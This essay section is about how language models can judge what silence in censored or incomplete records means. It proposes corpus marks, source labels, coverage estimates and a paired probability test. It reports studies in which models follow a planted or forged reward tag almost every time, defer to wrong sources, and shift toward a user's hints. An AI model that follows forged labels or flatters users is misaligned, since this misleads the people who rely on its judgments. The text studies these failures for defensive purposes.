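For a developer already planning to train a new model, the easiest option is to keep the existing marks that show where material was withheld. When archivists at the US National Archives withhold a document from a file, they replace it with a withdrawal sheet, which typically lists the document's type, its date and the reason for withholding it. Agencies that release papers under the US Freedom of Information Act normally print a code beside each deletion, such as (b)(1) for classified information or (b)(6) for personal privacy.

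A website that blocks a page on legal grounds can also mark the block by returning status code 451, which Tim Bray's 2016 internet standard defines. The standard recommends that the site state who demanded the block and under which law. Lumen, a database at Harvard University, collects requests to remove material from the web, including many sent to Google.

Preparing a corpus usually removes these marks. Common Crawl stores failed requests separately from the pages it fetched, and developers usually build corpora from the fetched pages, so the corpora leave out 451 responses. Software that extracts text from a scan may output nothing for a blacked-out paragraph. Developers' own filters also delete pages without leaving a note. A filter could instead leave one line recording that it had removed a news article from a certain site and date.

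Unlike a plain deletion, a line like that gives the model words to predict during training. AbsenceBench shows that marks help a model find gaps in a document it is reading. Training on marked removals might make a model better at weighing silence, but this is still only a proposal.

A model that often sees marks may also learn to treat unmarked text as complete, which would be a mistake because the censors who most want to hide a killing are the least likely to admit to a deletion. In the earlier village example, a silent village has a 5.6% chance of a killing when the chance of suppression is 50%. If half of all suppressed villages carry a mark, whether or not anyone died there, the chance of a killing in a silent village with no mark falls to 4.1%. A model that assumed every removal leaves a mark would estimate 1.1%.

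### Attaching source, date and place

Developers usually train models on text without labels. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, points out that such models have to tell sources apart mainly by style. A developer could instead begin each document with a line giving its web address, date and place, so that the model can learn which claims come from which sources.

Developers already have a reason to do this, because labels can make training more efficient. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, trained small models with different labels above each document. With the full web address, a model needed only 60 billion tokens (word fragments) to match a model trained on 100 billion without labels. A detailed quality score worked about as well, but a three-level score made no noticeable difference. Probes trained on the models' internal activity showed that detailed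 labels had slightly improved how the models represented a document's topic.

The method has also been used beyond small experiments. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose developers put the content type, language, domain and source before each training text.

In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether labels help a model choose between competing facts. They trained models on English-language news from four continents, with and without labels above each article giving its web address, country and continent. They then asked the models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. Each question came in two versions with different countries, and a model got credit only if its preference moved towards the right answer in both.

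The gains were small. Among the larger models, the one trained with labels switched correctly in 24.1% of pairs, compared with 21.4% for the one trained without them, although both received the country along with the question. The team trained each model only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

A developer could also split training text at the date of a press law and compare what models trained on either side of it learned. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) split text by date in a similar way, training separate models on two-year slices from 2013 to 2024. To answer a question about a given date, their system ignores every model whose text runs past that date. This cut errors from using later knowledge by up to 15%.

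None of these experiments concerned suppression, but one shows a limit that is relevant to it. When Mukherjee and colleagues left out all the news from one continent, the labels did not make up for the loss. Labels help a model organise what it has read, but if a censor destroyed a village's reports, there are no documents to label.

A developer could partly fix this by adding documents about the corpus itself. One document might record that the corpus contains twelve newspapers from a district in 2018 and none from 2019, or that a press law took effect in between. This is also a proposal. A model could learn from these documents as it does from any other text, but they would have to be common enough for the model to remember them.

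### Training models to stop when a premise is missing

Many models still answer when a question lacks information they need. Given a maths problem with a missing number, a model may note that it needs the number, then assume a value and calculate an answer from it. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to stop and ask for the missing information.

They took ordinary maths problems, deleted one sentence containing a number from each, and checked that the problem had become unsolvable. They mixed these equally with complete problems and trained the models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying text to imitate. The reward worked as follows:

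- If the problem was incomplete, the model earned a reward for pointing this out. The reward halved with each earlier turn the model had wasted, so it paid to ask at once.
- The training program then supplied the missing sentence, and the model earned a larger reward for solving the problem.
- If the problem was complete, the model earned a reward for a correct answer and a penalty for asking anyway.

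Before training, the smallest Qwen2.5 model spotted 4.6% of the incomplete problems and went on to solve 1.8%. After training, it spotted 90.8% and solved 61.6%. Training the same model to imitate good examples instead raised the figures only to 64.6% and 31.6%.

On an equal mixture of complete and incomplete problems, 96% of the model's claims that something was missing were correct, so it was not scoring well on incomplete problems just by asking about everything. Its accuracy on ordinary complete problems also rose, from 52.0% to 69.7%.

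For a question about a killing in a village, the missing premise is how well the text covers killings there. A developer could reward a model for asking whether reporters were free to write, or for looking it up, before it draws any conclusion from silence. Nobody has shown that the maths training would carry over to such questions. In the experiment, the program always supplied the missing sentence, but a user asking about the village may know no more about its press than the model does.

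The right response also differs. A maths problem with a missing number has no answer, but when the records are silent and the press law is unknown, a model can still give a chance of between 1.1% and 9.6%. A model that learned only to stop would not give the user this range, which could be useful.

### Supplying an estimate of coverage

The most laborious option is to estimate coverage separately for each place, period and subject, and give the model the relevant figure along with the question. But this needs no new training, so people who use a finished model can do it too.

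*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models need this help. In one example, a model has to decide whether any paper at a conference had the phrase "calibrated retrieval" in its title, given a list of titles that don't contain it. The answer is no if the list is the official index of the whole conference, but unknown if it is the top twenty results of a search or a complete index of only the main part of the conference.

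The team built 2,500 pairs like this, each with the same question and the same visible facts but different coverage. With plain instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered both versions correctly in 47.6% of pairs, Qwen3.5-9B in 42.8% and Gemma 4 12B in 23.2%. The usual mistake was to answer "no" when the record was incomplete.

Models did worst when only the type of source showed whether the record was complete. In these cases, they recognised complete sources at least 82% of the time across the main prompts, but incomplete ones at most 28% of the time. This suggests they would handle censored text poorly, because it rarely comes with a statement that it is incomplete.

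Min and colleagues also had the models write down what the question covered and what the evidence covered before deciding. Compared with only explaining the rule, this raised the share of pairs that Haiku got right from 67.1% to 75.8% and Qwen's share from 60.0% to 66.1%, but lowered Gemma's from 50.5% to 42.6%. When these answers were wrong, the models' first mistake was most often in describing what the evidence covered. A coverage figure from an outside source would replace that step.

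#### Whether models use the figure

An outside figure helps only if the model gives it the right weight. Three studies from 2026 examined a similar task, in which models respond to a stated figure or label for a source's reliability.

- *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong answer from a source of stated reliability. As the stated figure rose from 20% to 90%, the rate at which a Gemma model went along with the error rose from 1.3% to 58.6%. For GPT-5.4 it rose only from 7.4% to 9.6%.
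- *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) attached reliability labels to corrupted search results. Every model used the results less often when the label was low than when it was high, but the difference could be as small as 78% against 83%.
- Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small models hints on questions with four options. A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its hint should have no effect. The models still moved towards the suggested answer, even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as zero.

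It therefore seems safer to leave the arithmetic to a program. The program would apply the formula to the prior, the coverage and the chance of suppression, and the model would explain the result. This proposal is modest, since current models already use calculators and search tools.

The coverage figure could come from checking the corpus against an independent list, as with the hospital's deaths. The model should include this figure in its answer. For the village, it might write that it found no report of a killing, but that newspapers there would probably have reported only about one killing in twenty, so the lack of reports is hardly evidence either way. A user who knows the district can then dispute the "one in twenty", which they couldn't do if the model had answered only that no killing took place.

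### A proposed test with paired cases

The test proposed here checks whether a model gives silence the right weight. It uses the same idea as Min and colleagues' pairs, but the model must answer with a probability. Each case describes an invented village and includes a year of its newspaper, which doesn't mention a killing. The case also states that one village in ten had a killing that year and that false reports appear in 1% of newspapers. The two cases in a pair differ only in record-keeping. In one, the newspaper would report 90% of killings, and in the other, a ban cuts this to 5%.

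The calculated answers are 1.1% and 9.6%, as in the earlier example. Invented villages are useful because a model can't have learned about them in training, and a developer is unlikely to have trained it to withhold facts about them.

The table scores three imaginary models by how far their odds are from the calculated odds. The last column divides each model's odds for the village with the ban by its odds for the village without one. The correct ratio is 9.5.

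| Answers (free press, ban) | Odds with a free press | Odds under a ban | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 2% | 1.8 times too high | 5.2 times too low | 1 |
| 60%, 60% | 134 times too high | 14 times too high | 1 |
| 1%, 10% | 1.1 times too low | Almost exact | 11 |

Only the third model accounts for the difference in record-keeping. The model that answers 2% to both treats a censored newspaper like a free one, and the model that answers 60% to both treats any silence as a cover-up, although silence alone should not raise the chance of a killing above 10% here.

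A common score is the squared difference between the answer and the correct probability, so 0 is perfect. On average, the model that answers 60% would score 0.30. The model that answers 2% would score 0.003, which looks nearly perfect even though the model ignored the ban. Comparing odds instead of probabilities avoids this problem. Including pairs with a prior of 50% also helps, because the correct answers are then 9% and 49%. A model that ignored the ban would answer about 9% both times, and any score would show the error.

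#### Controls

A model could pass the basic test by giving a higher number whenever the word "ban" appears. The controls below would catch this and several other shortcuts. The first four use cases where nothing relevant was suppressed.

| Control | Correct answer | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| There is no ban, but the area has no local reporter and coverage is only 5% | 9.6% | Reacting to censorship instead of coverage |
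| A ban applies only to gambling advertisements | 1.1% | Treating all censorship as relevant |
| Two villages in different countries both have 90% coverage | 1.1% for both | Judging by a country's reputation |
| The press is free, but a user with no inside knowledge hints at a cover-up | 1.1% | Agreeing with the user |
| Killings are under a ban, but the newspaper prints a report of one | 36% | Dismissing a report because it has one source |
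| Killings are under a ban, and the archive has a trace of removal | 46% | Never becoming suspicious |

The prompt would have to state the trace rates from the earlier example, because the last answer uses them. The user's hint is worth testing because the small models that Guo and colleagues studied shifted their answers even when the hint came from the user's dog.

#### From stated figures to real silence

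A model that does well when the prompt states the coverage may still fail to infer it from a description. A harder test would leave out the figures and say only, for example, that two reporters are in prison or that the interior ministry owns the newspaper. This test has no single correct probability, but the evaluator can ask the model to estimate the coverage and check whether its answer follows from that estimate.

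If a model estimates the coverage under the ban at 20%, its answer should be 8.2%, given the same prior and rate of false reports. If it answers 2%, it accounted for the ban when estimating coverage but didn't use that estimate in its answer. If it estimates the coverage at 90% despite the two reporters in prison, the mistake is in the coverage estimate itself.

These versions all put the newspaper in the prompt. To test silence in a training corpus, researchers would have to train small models on text about an invented country. They could write text for 10,000 villages with a free press and 10,000 under a ban, including ordinary news and discussion of the press law, and remove reports at the chosen rates. They could then ask each model about the silent villages with no documents in the prompt. This would show whether a model can learn from its corpus that silence means different things in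 different places.

### Why abstaining is not enough

Developers have worked on getting models to respond "I don't know" when they lack an answer. One measure of this is the guessing rate, which is how often a model guesses on the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

A low rate is useful, since a model that guesses may invent a killing or deny a real one. But the rate doesn't show how many questions a model can answer correctly, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines 5. Its rate is 75% (15/20). Another answers only 20 correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 72, and its rate is 10% (8/80).

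Such a model would also be useless for weighing silence. If it answers "I don't know" about both villages in a pair, its answers aren't false, but they omit that a free newspaper's silence cuts the odds of a killing to about a tenth. A user couldn't rely on it to find out which of two districts is safer to travel through.

Asking a model to be more cautious can replace one error with another. When Min and colleagues told Qwen3.5-9B to answer "unknown" if in doubt, it wrongly concluded "no" from incomplete records 13.0% of the time, down from 26.9%. But it also answered "unknown" for 30.6% of the complete records, up from 13.2%. The paired test would catch this because a model has to get both cases right.

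### Forged labels

A ministry that censors newspapers can also label its own archive as complete. A model that had learned to rely on such labels would be easier to deceive than one that had never seen them.

In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) show how strong this reliance can be. They gave three models extra training on multiple-choice questions in which the tag "Reward: 5" always appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the tag to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Telling two of the models to ignore the tag hardly helped. A nonsense word in place of "Reward" had nearly the same effect, so the models did not need to understand the label.

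When the questions had no tags, the same models still answered 72% to 78% of them correctly on average. A developer who tested the models only on untagged questions would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

The effect may be weaker for coverage labels, because they describe a record and don't point to an answer. Still, the experiment suggests some precautions. Developers can assign the labels themselves, using evidence the publisher doesn't control, and remove any that arrive with the text. They can also put false labels on some test cases, as Jia and Wu did, and check whether the model follows them.

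Training on imperfect labels may also help. On a set of science questions, a model trained with a tag that was right only half the time followed a misplaced tag in 5.3% of cases, compared with 94.6% for a model trained with a perfect tag. But a model trained to ignore bad labels may also ignore good ones.

It is better to treat a label as evidence that could be wrong. If one in ten free-press labels is wrong, the chance that a killing took place in a silent village with that label is 2.0%, not 1.1%.

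### Disputed labels

Governments rarely agree that their press is unfree, and many would object to a model that gives less weight to their newspapers. A developer might also face pressure to label a country's press as free in order to sell a product there. Even neutral raters change their minds, as they did when they moved the US government's foreign broadcasters from independent to controlled.

A single score for each country would make this worse and would often be wrong. A newspaper in a free country may cover elections well and police abuse badly, as in the Detroit example. The text of a press law, the ownership of a newspaper and the number of reporters in prison are easier to check than a rating of "unfree", and they also show which subjects are likely to be missing.

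Coverage measured against an independent list of killings is harder to dispute than either, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the government. Critics can still argue that the list contains unusual cases, so the model should name the list it relied on. The same method should apply to gaps that no government caused, such as those left when a newspaper in a democracy blocks AI companies' crawlers.

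Where the dispute remains, a model can give the chance of a killing as about 1% if the newspapers were free to report one and about 10% if they weren't, and list the evidence for each view.

### The risk of false suspicion

A model trained on many examples of suppression may overestimate how common it is. A training set with equal numbers of suppressed and free records is convenient, but the model may learn a suppression rate of 50% from it. If suppression actually follows only 5% of killings, the correct probability of a killing in a silent village is 1.6%, but this model would give 5.6%.

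Developers can reduce the risk by varying the mixture and telling the model which mixture is in use, so that it has to use the stated rate instead of memorising one. They can also penalise unfounded suspicion, as Qiu, Wu and colleagues penalised unnecessary questions. The usual limits on suspicion still apply, including the need to name a suppressor who could have reached every silent source.

Evaluators need to test the wording of an answer as well as the number. A model might correctly calculate a 9.6% probability of a killing and then write that the authorities "may have covered up a killing", which many readers would take as an accusation. Evaluators could show people the answers and ask how likely they think a killing is. If the typical reply is 40%, the wording has misled them.

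The controls with a free press are the most direct check for this side effect. Suppose that before the extra training a model answers 2% to both cases in a pair, and afterwards it answers 6% for the village with a free press and 10% for the village under the ban. Its answer for the censored village has improved, but it now greatly overestimates the danger in the other. If most of the places users ask about have a free press, the training has made the model worse overall.
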